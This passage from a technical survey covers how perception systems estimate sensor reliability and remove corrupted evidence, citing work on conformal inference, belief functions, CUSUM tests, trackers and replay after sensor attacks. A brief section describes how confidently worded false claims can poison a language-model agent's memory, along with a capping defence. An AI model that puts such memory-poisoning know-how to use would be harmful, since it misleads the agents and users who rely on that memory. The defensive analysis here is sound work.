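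Fog can also corrupt the estimate of the new frequencies. The working camera from the obstacle example raises an alarm for 95% of obstacles and 2% of clear paths. If it raises alarms in 6.65% of scenes, the system can calculate that 5% of them contain obstacles, because 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0665. The fully degraded camera raises alarms in half of all scenes, whether or not they contain an obstacle. From those alarms, the same calculation would give an estimate of 52%, and the system would raise its scores because of the fault.

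Another correction assumes instead that the mix of images has changed but the right label for a given image hasn't. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, explains that engineers can then give more weight to the calibration examples most like the new data. If 2% of the calibration images show night scenes and the car now drives at night half the time, each night image gets 25 times its usual weight. This method needs some calibration images from each new condition, so it can't correct for fog if none of the images show fog.

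### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a *prediction set* that should contain the true label at a chosen rate. To aim for 90%, an engineer looks at the probabilities that the model gave to the true labels in a calibration set, and finds a threshold that 90% of them meet. If the threshold is 15%, an output of 60% pedestrian, 25% cyclist, 10% signpost and 5% other gives the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. The model's probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, but new data must resemble the calibration data.

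Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this last requirement by adjusting the error level after every result:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The target error rate is α, the current level is $\alpha_t$, and γ sets the size of each step. The value of $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.100 to 0.091, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it from 0.100 to 0.101, which makes them slightly smaller, so nine hits cancel one miss.

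The average error rate over *T* outputs then stays close to the target, however the conditions change:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the same numbers, the average over 10,000 outputs is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. Over 100 outputs, the bound is 91 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream.

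A car's average error rate can hide a period when its perception system fails often. If the system's prediction sets miss the true label in half of 1,000 foggy frames and in 5.6% of 9,000 clear ones, the overall error rate is about 10%. The guarantee of 90% average coverage would also hold if the system returned every possible label 90% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time, but a planner could learn nothing from those sets.

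The method also requires the true label after each output. A car may get that label a few seconds later, when it is closer to the object, or never. When the label arrives, the update changes only future sets. If a set issued ten seconds earlier contained "clear" and left out "obstacle", the update doesn't correct it.

### Discounting in Dempster–Shafer theory

Calibration and prediction sets both require data on outcomes. When a system has only an estimate of how far to trust a source, it can use *Dempster–Shafer theory* to weaken that source's evidence. Each source distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on {obstacle} supports an obstacle, mass on {clear} supports a clear path, and mass on {obstacle, clear} supports neither and represents "unknown".

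To discount a source, the system multiplies each committed mass by one minus the discount rate and moves the remainder to "unknown". *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) defines the discount rate as one minus the degree of belief that the source is reliable. If the system is 60% confident in a camera, the rate is 0.4:

| | Obstacle | Clear | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
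| Camera's original masses | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After discounting by 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Lowering only the probability of an obstacle would turn doubt about the camera into evidence for a clear path. If the system reduced that probability from 0.80 to 0.48, the probability of a clear path would rise from 0.20 to 0.52. Discounting instead reduces the support for both possibilities, which is the right response to undercutting evidence.

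A full probability calculation also avoids this mistake, because it moves the probability back towards its starting value, 10% in the obstacle example. Discounting has the advantage of not needing a starting value, but this usually only postpones the choice of one until the system has to act. One common method divides the unknown mass equally between the possibilities, which raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.48 to 0.71. Dividing it according to the 10% starting value gives 0.53. If the system discounts the camera completely, these methods give 50% and 10%.

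When sources disagree strongly, small discounts can change the result completely. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) shows this with two expert analysts, and it can also happen with two sensors. Suppose a camera gives a mass of 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "signpost", while a lidar gives 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "signpost". Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. This leaves only "signpost", with a mass of 1, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. If the system first discounts the camera by 1% and the lidar by 2%, the result is 0.66 for "pedestrian", 0.32 for "cyclist" and 0.01 for "signpost".

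The discount rates therefore need a sound basis, but the theory sets them without considering the evidence being combined. A conflict this strong is a reason to think that at least one sensor is less reliable than assumed. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) describes two ways to estimate a source's reliability, from its past errors or from how much it currently conflicts with the other sources. Relying on current conflict penalises a lone sensor that is right when the others share a fault. The next section covers the running estimate needed to use past errors.

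A single rate also discounts all of a camera's reports equally, though fog may hide pedestrians long before it hides lorries. *Contextual discounting* lets the reliability depend on which possibility is true, for example whether the object is a pedestrian or a lorry.

### Applying a new calibration to old outputs

Suppose a car detects at 10:20 that it is in fog. Over the next 20 minutes, it checks its camera's outputs against a sensor that still works and finds that outputs with a confidence score of 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time. It would be useful to apply this figure to the outputs from before 10:20 as well.

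To recalibrate an earlier output, the system needs its raw score. If the system stored only the calibrated probability, it can sometimes recover the raw score. For example, if temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 produced a probability of 0.75, the raw score was 0.9. Isotonic regression doesn't allow this, because it gives every raw score within a range the same probability.

To restore outputs that it wrongly rejected, the system must also have logged their raw scores. Suppose it uses the earlier detector, whose training scenes contained obstacles half the time, and keeps any detection with at least a 10% chance of being real. On a road where it assumes that 5% of scenes contain obstacles, a raw score of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.07, so it drops the detection. If the true share turns out to be 20%, the probability should have been 0.27, and the system should restore the detection.

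Raw scores are not enough if the conditions differ. As with the timestamped alarms in the previous section, the 60% figure applies only to outputs from the same fog. The perception model and its image processing must also be the same, because a software update can change what a score of 0.9 means. If it is unclear whether the fog had already formed, the system can average the foggy and clear calibrations, weighted by the chance of each condition, as it did for the camera's two states. It should take the score into account when estimating the chance of fog, since some scores are more common in fog than in clear air.

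The outputs that the car checked may not represent the ones that need correcting. If the second sensor confirms only nearby objects, the measured success rate will probably be too high for distant ones. Calibrating distant outputs better would require separate checks, perhaps from when the car later passed the objects.

These conditions follow from how calibration works, but there is little experimental evidence for recalibrating past outputs. Ovadia et al., Lehmann et al. and Beemelmanns et al. all tested calibrators on separate test images, not on a log of outputs a system had already used. Changing the logged probabilities also doesn't update the beliefs built on them, such as the counts in Heckman et al.'s map, until the system recomputes those beliefs.

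## Tracking the reliability of a source over time

Many of the calculations so far used a known reliability, such as 95% in normal operation or 70% in fog. Engineers can measure these figures before a camera goes into use, but they go out of date as lenses get scratched, seasons change and developers update the model. *Reliability tracking* instead keeps a running estimate of how often the source has been right recently, which differs from monitors that judge single inputs and recalibration that corrects scores.

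### Counting with gradual forgetting

The simplest tracker keeps one count of correct outputs, *a*, and one of wrong outputs, *b*, and estimates reliability as *a*/(*a* + *b*). To make old outputs matter less, it multiplies both counts by a factor λ before adding each new result:

$$a_t=\lambda a_{t-1}+x_t,\qquad b_t=\lambda b_{t-1}+(1-x_t),\qquad \hat r_t=\frac{a_t}{a_t+b_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. With λ = 1, past outputs keep their full weight. With λ = 0.9, each past output keeps 90% of its weight at each step, so an output from 20 steps ago counts for 12% as much as a new one.

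Suppose a camera was right on 95 of its first 100 outputs, and then dirt on the lens lowers its reliability from 0.95 to 0.5. On average, 10 of the next 20 outputs are correct, so the tracker without forgetting has counted 105 correct outputs out of 120, and its estimate is 0.88. That estimate would take 350 outputs after the fall to reach 0.60. A tracker with λ = 0.9 that had settled at 0.95 drops below 0.60 by the fifteenth output, and after 20 outputs its estimate is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.55.

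The tracker without forgetting responds even more slowly after a long good record. If the camera had issued 10,000 outputs before it got dirty, the tracker would still read 0.95 after 20 bad ones.

Forgetting makes the reliability estimate noisier when nothing has changed. With λ = 0.9, one wrong output lowers an estimate of 0.95 to 0.86, and two in a row lower it to 0.77. If its errors are independent, a camera that is right 95% of the time makes two errors in a row about once every 420 outputs, or every 14 seconds at 30 outputs a second.

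| Weight kept at each step | Average reading 20 outputs after the fall | Typical fluctuation while reliability is steady at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, after 100 outputs | 0.88 | ±0.02 |
| 99% | 0.87 | ±0.02 |
| 95% | 0.66 | ±0.03 |
| 90% | 0.55 | ±0.05 |

The last tracker is as noisy as a plain average of 19 outputs, however long it runs.

Counts can also fade with time instead of with each output. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for vehicles that share their detections, in which each set of counts gradually returns to its starting values. This keeps the estimate defined when no new evidence arrives, but it also lets a source with a bad record regain its initial standing by staying silent.

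### Detecting a sudden change

A designer can avoid some of the noise by using a slow tracker with a separate test for sudden changes. The *cumulative-sum test*, which Liu and colleagues use to screen for suspicious sources, compares a normal error rate, $p_0$, with a higher one worth detecting, $p_1$. It keeps a score that rises with each error and falls with each correct output, but never below zero:

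$$S_t=\max\{0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t\},\qquad \ell_t=\begin{cases}\ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{if the output was wrong}\\ \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it was correct}\end{cases}$$

For the dirty lens, $p_0$ is 0.05 and $p_1$ is 0.5, so an error adds 2.30 and a correct output subtracts 0.64. With an alarm threshold of 5, the test detects the fall in reliability after about 7 outputs on average. While the camera is working normally, the test raises a false alarm about once every 1,300 outputs, or every 43 seconds at 30 outputs a second. Raising the threshold to 10 increases the delay to about 13 outputs and reduces false alarms to roughly one every 200,000 outputs, or nearly two hours. These figures assume independent errors, but errors in consecutive frames of the same scene tend to occur together, which would produce more false alarms.

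After an alarm, the tracker can discard its old counts and start again. The last time the score was zero is an estimate of when the fault began, which helps the system choose which stored outputs to reconsider.

The test works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. If reliability falls only to 0.85, the score still drifts downwards on average, so the test raises an alarm only after an unlucky run of errors. The fading counts would show this smaller decline sooner.

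### Estimating reliability from agreement

All of these methods require information about whether each output was right, which a car often never receives. One alternative is to compare sources with each other.

Suppose three detectors each report whether an obstacle is present. Their errors are independent, and each detector is equally reliable for obstacles and clear paths. If detector *i* is right with probability $r_i$, two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

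$$A_{ij}=r_ir_j+(1-r_i)(1-r_j),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2A_{ij}-1=(2r_i-1)(2r_j-1)$$

Three agreement rates give three equations for three unknown reliabilities. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. Then

$$(2r_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

so detector 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for detector 2 and 70% for detector 3. It has to assume that the detectors are right more often than wrong, because reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement. Two detectors would not be enough, since 74% agreement also fits a perfect detector paired with one that is right 74% of the time.

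Shared errors can make the reliability estimates badly wrong. Suppose two cameras behind one dirty windscreen are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. A lidar is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The cameras always agree with each other, and each agrees with the lidar 66% of the time. Solving the equations gives a reliability of 100% for both cameras and 66% for the lidar. Collecting more data would make the system more confident in this wrong result.

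In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) use agreement to estimate how far to trust each source in a network of vehicles and roadside sensors, any of which an attacker may control. Each source uses its own lidar data to estimate which areas it can see, and sends this estimate to a central computer along with the objects it is tracking. The computer predicts which objects the source should have reported and compares this prediction with the actual report, so a car loses no trust for missing a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Each comparison produces a trust value and a confidence in that value, which update a probability distribution over the source's trust. Hallyburton and Pajic let this trust change over time because an attack can begin at any moment.

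In simulated traffic, the method identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy, and weighting sources by trust removed 94% of the tracking error that the attacks added. But the method partly defines a trustworthy source as one that agrees with other trusted sources. If most of a network shares a fault, an accurate source may lose trust. The same can happen if several vehicles relay one vehicle's detection and the central computer counts the copies as separate evidence.

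### Learning error rates from object permanence

Assumptions about the world can help expose a detector's errors when there are no other detectors to compare it with. For example, objects in a room normally stay there while a camera moves. If a detector reports a chair in nine views but not in the tenth, it probably missed it in the tenth.

*Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) presents MetaGen, a model that assumes *object permanence*, meaning that objects do not appear or vanish between observations. MetaGen receives only a detector's outputs, without the correct answers or access to the network. For example, suppose a detector processes a scene three times and reports a cone and a cylinder, then a cone, a cylinder and a sphere, and finally only a cone. The likeliest explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and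 that the detector hallucinated the sphere once and missed the cylinder once. MetaGen learns from many such scenes which objects the detector tends to miss and which it tends to hallucinate.

For each category of object *c*, MetaGen estimates a miss rate $M_c$ and a false-alarm rate $FA_c$. If the object is present, the detector reports it in a given view with probability $1-M_c$. If it is absent, the detector reports it with probability $FA_c$. MetaGen infers the error rates *v* and the contents of the scenes *w* together from the observations *o*:

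$$P(v,w_1,\dots,w_T\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)\;\propto\;P(v)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(o_t\mid w_t,v)\,P(w_t)$$

It approximates this with a *particle filter*, which keeps 100 competing guesses and favours those that best explain the observations.

A detector's error rates can justify rejecting what it reports in most views. Suppose a detector misses spheres 10% of the time and falsely reports them 40% of the time, and it reports a sphere in three of five views. The probability of this pattern is 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 if there is a sphere and 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.023 if there isn't, so the evidence favours no sphere by about three to one. If a detector often missed spheres but almost never falsely reported them, two sightings in five would be strong evidence of a sphere.

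The online version of MetaGen estimates the contents of each scene as it arrives, using the detector error rates learned so far. After all the scenes have been processed, the retrospective version holds the error rates at their final values and re-estimates every scene. It can therefore withdraw an early conclusion that relied on spheres the detector had falsely reported, or restore an object that it had rejected. This is an example of inferring the past afresh, the approach described in the first section.

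Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors. Each detector had its own miss and false-alarm rates for five kinds of object, averaging 17%. It observed 75 scenes, with 5 to 15 views of each. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of objects, which guessing would do 8% of the time.

| Method | Scenes exactly right |
|---|---|
| Retrospective MetaGen | 85.6% |
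| Keep objects seen in at least 54% of views (threshold chosen using the right answers) | 83.1% |
| MetaGen with fixed error rates | 80.7% |
| Keep objects seen in more than half of views | 80.3% |

The online version improved from 76.6% at the start to 84.9% after 40 scenes, so the second pass could improve early conclusions the most. The average advantage over majority thresholding was only about five percentage points because most observations contained few errors, and thresholding works well in such cases. When 34% of the detector's reports about the presence or absence of objects were wrong, MetaGen got 58.9% of scenes exactly right, compared with 19.2% for thresholding.

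The simulated detectors matched the model's assumptions, with constant error rates and independent errors from view to view. A real detector might mistake the same poster for a person in every view, and the assumption of object permanence would then reinforce the error. Real detectors appeared only in demonstrations, which did not measure accuracy.

### Tests on real detectors

A later model supplied some of the missing evidence. Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCOG*, which reached its final published form in 2024, add the objects' positions in three dimensions and assume that the camera's own position is known. They paired the model with three pretrained detectors of different designs and tested it on computer-rendered videos of a room with up to three objects. The model learned from 50 videos, again without the right answers, and these are the accuracies on 50 others:

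| Detector | Detector alone | MetaCOG with fixed error rates | MetaCOG with learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Using learned error rates gave more accurate results than all three detectors' own outputs. For DETR, fixed rates did about as well, perhaps because they happened to be close to the true rates. For Faster R-CNN, the fixed rates assumed an average of one false detection per frame in every category, when the real figure was below 0.05. The model therefore rejected many correct detections, and accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.58, which was worse than ignoring reliability altogether.

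Berke and colleagues also used MetaCOG's conclusions as training labels for Faster R-CNN. The detector's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, even though MetaCOG was only 76% accurate on the test videos.

The study used real detectors, but in rendered rooms where nothing moved. On a street, a pedestrian who disappears from the detections may have walked away, so the change may not be a detector error. A car can still apply the method to signs, kerbs and buildings, but the error rates learned from those may not hold for people.

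### When reliability estimates help

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests a memory for language-model agents that stores facts as probabilities, such as the chance that a person works for each of several employers. Each new claim, weighted by its reliability, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. The study concerns claims in text rather than perception, and its tests include the case where the system has no information about which evidence to trust.

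On three long conversations from a standard test, this Bayesian update gave no clear benefit over keeping the latest claim. Singh attributed this to the memory having assigned every claim the same reliability. In a synthetic test with contradictory claims, Bayesian updating with constant reliability scored 67.1, below the 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. When reliability varied between claims and the memory received the true values, Bayesian updating scored 100, compared with 74.3 for keeping the latest claim and 48.2 for choosing the most frequent claim.

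If the memory assigns every source the same reliability, it can't give one careful statement more weight than two careless ones. A perception system that weighted a fogged camera and a clean one equally would have the same problem, although Singh's experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be.

Singh then estimated reliability from wording, giving "confirmed" a high value and "I think" a low one. Across four kinds of synthetic scenario, the memory again scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest claim. This was partly because those scenarios were designed to pair confident wording with true claims. In a fifth kind, where the true claims were hedged and the false ones sounded certain, the memory scored 0, compared with 42 for keeping the latest claim.

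Attackers could exploit this, since confidently worded false claims received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore caps a claim's reliability at the level assigned to its channel. With the cap, 50 false claims from a channel rated 0.2 failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted claims. The protection fails once the channel's rating exceeds about 0.55. When true corrections arrived through a channel rated 0.3, the cap also reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% on average.

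A detector's confidence score, like confident wording, comes from the source whose reliability is in question, so a tracker needs other evidence to judge either.

### Separate records for separate conditions

Suppose a camera is right 97% of the time in clear air and 70% in fog, and spends a tenth of its time in fog. A single slow tracker will estimate its accuracy at about 94%, which is too low for clear air and far too high for fog. If the system keeps separate counts for clear air and fog, it can switch to 70% without waiting for new errors, but only once a monitor recognises the fog.

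Keeping separate records leaves less data in each. If the camera has issued only eight outputs in fog and five were right, the raw estimate of 63% could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. The tracker can start each new record with the camera's overall figure, counted as a few earlier outputs. Liu and colleagues do this when they open a record for a particular source and object. If the overall figure of 94% counts as 10 outputs, the eight real ones bring the estimate to (9.4 + 5)/18, or 80%. After 80 outputs in fog with 56 correct, the estimate is 73%, close to the true 70%.

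Here the starting figure overstated reliability because it came mostly from clear-weather records. A fleet could instead start from the fog records of other vehicles with the same camera and software, if their lenses are in similar condition.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of weather also makes it harder to decide how old evidence should fade. If every output makes all the records fade, a car will lose its snow record long before the next winter. If only new snow outputs make the snow record fade, it will last until then, but the lens may have aged and a software update may have replaced the detector. Fading the records slowly with time and resetting them after each model update reduces both problems.

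### Sources that are reliable until it matters

A detector's average reliability can be high even if it often fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose 990 of its last 1,000 outputs concerned parked cars and 99% of those were right, while the other 10 concerned children near the road and only half were right. Its overall reliability is 98.5%. Calculating reliability separately for each class shows how much worse the detector does on children, although 10 outputs give only a rough estimate.

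An attacker can exploit this. Liu and colleagues consider a compromised vehicle that hides one oncoming car from neighbouring vehicles and reports everything else correctly. If it reports on 50 objects in every frame, 98% of its reports are right, and watching it for longer doesn't change that figure. Making the tracker more sensitive would penalise honest vehicles for their ordinary mistakes.

The SABER method first runs the cumulative-sum test on each pair of source and object, to find repeated omissions or unsupported reports of objects near at least one vehicle. It then keeps separate counts for each pair that fails the test, and updates them by comparing the source's reports with those of the other vehicles. The comparison excludes the suspect source's own evidence, past and present, so that this evidence cannot be used to support the source's reports. A contradiction counts heavily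 when the other vehicles have strong evidence about the object, and not at all when their evidence is evenly balanced.

The lowest of these pair scores limits the trust in the source as a whole, so 49 correct reports can't make up for one persistently false one. SABER also keeps recent contradictions from the screening period and adds them to the record when the record opens, so evidence that first looked like ordinary error can later count against the source.

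Liu and colleagues compared SABER with Hallyburton and Pajic's method on simulated driving scenes. They measured how often each defence assigns a lower trust score to a randomly chosen attacker than to a randomly chosen honest vehicle, which would be 0.5 for guessing. SABER improved this measure by up to 0.427 when vehicles shared finished object reports and by up to 0.337 when they shared the internal features of their networks.

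The approach depends on the attack lasting long enough to detect. This is often realistic because trackers keep objects through brief gaps in detection. Liu and colleagues cite one that drops an established object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. The study also assumes a single attacker, so it doesn't establish how well SABER would work if several vehicles supported the same false claim or shared the same blind spot.

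Even a perfect record on the critical cases is limited evidence of reliability. A detector that fails on 1% of children near the road would still get 300 in a row right about 5% of the time. That calculation assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. An attacker can choose a case that doesn't, and a tracker that learns from errors cannot react until the first error has occurred.

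## Removing evidence already absorbed by trackers, maps and models

A reliability tracker reacts only after a source has made errors, and by then the system has often merged bad outputs with good ones. Giving the source's later outputs less weight leaves the old errors in place. Gammelli and colleagues describe two standard responses when a sensor feeding a Kalman filter gives faulty readings. The filter can assume more noise in that sensor's readings or, if the error looks like a steady bias, estimate the bias along with the rest of the state. Both responses mainly change how the filter treats later readings. Undoing the effect of past readings is harder, and the difficulty depends on how the system used them.

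### Subtracting a reading

Suppose a robot estimates the position of a fixed post along a wall. It starts with an estimate of 10 metres and a variance of 4. Two readings, each with a variance of 1, then put the post at 14 and 10 metres. The robot weights each value by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{10/4+14/1+10/1}{1/4+1/1+1/1}=\frac{26.5}{2.25}=11.8$$

If the lens was fogged when the robot took the reading of 14, the robot can subtract 14 from the top of the fraction and 1 from the bottom. The estimate becomes 12.5/1.25, or 10 metres, and the variance rises from 0.44 to 0.8. These are the values the robot would have if it had never used the foggy reading.

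The robot can use the same sums to withdraw part of a reading's influence. If fog only raised the reading's variance from 1 to 4, the robot replaces the 14 in the numerator with 14/4 and the 1 in the denominator with 1/4. The estimate becomes 16/1.5, or about 10.7 metres.

Subtraction needs an accurate log. If two programs each subtract the foggy reading, the estimate becomes −6 metres. If one camera frame instead reaches the filter through two programs and counts twice, the estimate becomes 12.5 metres, and subtracting one copy lowers it only to 11.8 because the other copy remains. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, records the "provenance parents" of each source and treats an exact duplicate with the same parents as adding no evidence. A system with such a record could also find all the outputs that came from a bad frame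 and withdraw them together.

### Why subtraction usually fails in a tracker

Now suppose the object is a pedestrian, whose possible movement between the two readings adds 1 to the variance. After the reading of 14, the estimate is 13.2 metres with a variance of 0.8, which grows to 1.8 before the next reading. The reading of 10 then brings the estimate to 11.1 metres.

Without the foggy reading, the estimate would be 10 metres. Subtracting the reading as before gives 6 metres, well below the starting estimate and both readings. The subtraction removes 1 from the precision, but the foggy reading was contributing only 0.36 by the time of the second reading, because the possible movement had made it less informative.

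Radar trackers need to remove an old measurement from a track when they decide that it belongs to a different vehicle. *GMTI radar track segment association and out-of-sequence measurement processing* (Zhang, 2011) notes that most real systems don't store past measurements, so they usually can't rerun the filter. Zhang's removal algorithm needs only the stored estimates and their covariances. *Optimal Removal of Out-of-Sequence Measurements from Tracks* (Zhang and Bar-Shalom, 2012) reports that the optimal method does significantly better than an earlier one-step approximation, especially when the removed measurement is nearly an outlier. This difference matters for perception because false detections are often outliers.

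Removing a measurement's contribution doesn't correct the later calculations and decisions that depended on it. Many sensor readings vary nonlinearly with position, and the filter approximates that relation around its current estimate. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, one metre of sideways movement changes the camera angle by about 2.9 degrees. If a bad reading has shifted the filter's estimate of the distance to 10 metres, the filter uses 5.7 degrees per metre and calculates only half the true movement. Every later camera reading then has the wrong effect on the estimate.

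Bad readings can also make a filter reject good ones. In the fixed post example, suppose the filter rejects any reading whose squared innovation, divided by its variance, exceeds 3.84, the 5% limit for a single measurement. The 14-metre reading has a value of 3.2, so the filter accepts it and moves its estimate to 13.2 metres. The 10-metre reading then has a value of 5.7, so the filter rejects it. If the system later subtracts the 14-metre reading, it returns to its starting estimate of 10 metres with a variance of 4. A filter that had never received the 14-metre reading would have accepted the 10-metre one and reached a variance of 0.8. Both estimates are 10 metres only because the good reading happened to match the starting estimate.

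### Replay from a checkpoint

The general remedy is to go back to an estimate saved before the bad reading and rerun the filter from there without that reading. The filter then recalculates its approximations and repeats its test for accepting each reading. This requires a buffer of past readings, including rejected ones.

Engineers already use replay for measurements that arrive late. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) explains that after correcting a past state, the filter has to redo the updates that followed, so the computation grows in proportion to their number. *A Modified Bayesian Framework for Multi-Sensor Target Tracking with Out-of-Sequence Measurements* describes reprocessing as accurate but says it requires a lot of storage and computation. At 30 readings a second, replaying 15 seconds takes 450 updates for each object. A computer that replays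 at 20 times real-time speed needs about 0.8 seconds to catch up, including the time to process readings that arrive during the replay.

Some systems save less data and rely more on prediction. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes *roll-forward recovery*, which starts from an old saved estimate and applies the control commands issued since then, using only the filter's prediction step. All parts of the saved estimate must come from the same instant, because an old position combined with a new velocity would describe a state the vehicle was never in.

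The checkpoint must also predate the fault, which is difficult when the alarm comes late. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) studies drones and rovers whose sensors receive false signals. Their system, DeLorean, records the vehicle's state in consecutive windows. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the previous one. Dash and colleagues chose windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds after measuring how long a gradual attack could go undetected. Their detector caught an attack on all the sensors at once within 3.3 seconds, but it could miss an attack on GPS alone for 15 to 18 seconds.

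Even with a window of that length, some states in the previous window may be corrupt. If an attack begins 10 seconds into one 15-second window and triggers an alarm 3 seconds into the next, the last 5 seconds of the saved window are already corrupt. Starting from a state older than the alarm by at least the longest detection delay is safer, but predictions from an older state have more time to drift. An unnoticed acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 5.6 metres after 15 seconds.

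DeLorean limits the drift by identifying which sensors are under attack and predicting only the quantities they measure, and it keeps using the others. Dash and colleagues compared it with a recovery method that disconnects every sensor. In one real flight with false GPS and accelerometer data, the comparison method sent a drone to 18 metres instead of 10 during take-off. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its intended path. In simulation, DeLorean completed every mission when the attack affected up to three types of sensor, while the other method completed 84% to 90%. When the attack affected all five types, both completed 82%, because DeLorean had no healthy sensors left.

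A mission counted as complete if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination. That margin is reasonable for a drone with ordinary GPS but far too coarse for keeping a car in its lane. The tests also had no obstacles.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) uses a fuller form of replay. Its system estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack. It also records which sensors contribute to which parts of the estimate, so an alarm about speed raises suspicion of every sensor that helps to measure speed. Once the system stops trusting a sensor, it returns to the oldest estimate in its buffer and re-runs the filter on the stored data, leaving out that sensor's readings.

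Andersson and Dán tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. The comparison methods gave suspicious readings less weight or relied on predictions alone during an attack. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in all 50 runs with each of these methods, while Andersson and Dán's method failed much less often. But if an attack lasts longer than the period the buffer covers, even the oldest stored estimate is corrupt, so replay starts from a bad state.

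An attack can also move from one sensor to another. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, gives an example in which one sensor receives false data from second 1 to second 3 and another from second 3 to second 5. A replay that excludes both sensors for all four seconds discards two seconds of good readings from each. To keep those readings, the system needs a start and end time for the period when each sensor is in doubt.

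Some tests leave out the delay before an alarm. *MDRC* (2026), a recovery method for traffic signals, assumes that a separate monitor triggers it, and its experiments apply it directly to corrupted data. This evaluates the recovery separately from the monitor, but it doesn't measure the damage done before the alarm.

Roll-forward recovery is also better suited to a vehicle's own state than to the objects around it, because a car has a log of its own steering and braking commands but not of a pedestrian's movements. In 15 seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover 21 metres in any direction. If the only sensor that detected the pedestrian is in doubt, an old checkpoint gives little information about where the pedestrian is now.

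### Switching off bad constraints in a map

Many mapping programs don't need a suitable checkpoint because they keep their evidence separate. They store a graph of the robot's past positions, joined by *constraints* such as "position 2 is one metre ahead of position 1". An optimiser finds the positions that best fit all the constraints. Removing a constraint and running the optimiser again gives the map that would have been built without it, provided the optimiser finds the best solution.

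The most damaging constraints come from false place recognition. Suppose a robot has travelled 100 metres down a corridor, measured by its wheels with a variance of 4. In its camera images, an identical doorway is then wrongly matched to the starting point, which adds a constraint that puts the robot at 0 metres with a variance of 1. A standard optimiser would place the robot at 20 metres.

*Switchable constraints* give the optimiser a way to reject the match. Each doubtful constraint gets a switch, *s*, between 0 and 1, and its cost becomes

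$$s^2d^2+\Phi(1-s)^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad s=\frac{\Phi}{\Phi+d^2}$$

Here *d* is the disagreement between the constraint and the map, in standard deviations, and Φ is the penalty for switching the constraint off. With Φ = 1, the false match is off by 100 standard deviations at the position estimated from the wheels, so its switch falls to 0.0001 and the robot stays at about 100 metres. The constraint remains in the graph, so if later evidence shows that the corridor did loop back, the disagreement shrinks and the switch rises again.

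Several false matches that agree with each other can still defeat the method. Suppose the robot's wheels slip badly, so the variance of the 100 metres is 1,600 instead of 4. Moving the robot's estimated position to the start then adds about 6 to the objective, while switching off one false match adds about 1, so the optimiser switches it off. If ten frames of the same doorway produce ten false matches, switching them all off adds about 10, so the optimiser moves the estimated position instead.

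The switches also respond only to disagreement. If a fogged camera produces a constraint that happens to fit the map, its switch stays near 1. A designer can add undercutting evidence by replacing the 1 in the second term with a lower target whenever a monitor flags the camera as unreliable. A target of 0.5 would reduce even a perfectly fitting constraint to a quarter of its normal weight. None of this works for old constraints that the program has merged into a summary to save memory, because they no longer have individual switches.

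### A map with a provenance record

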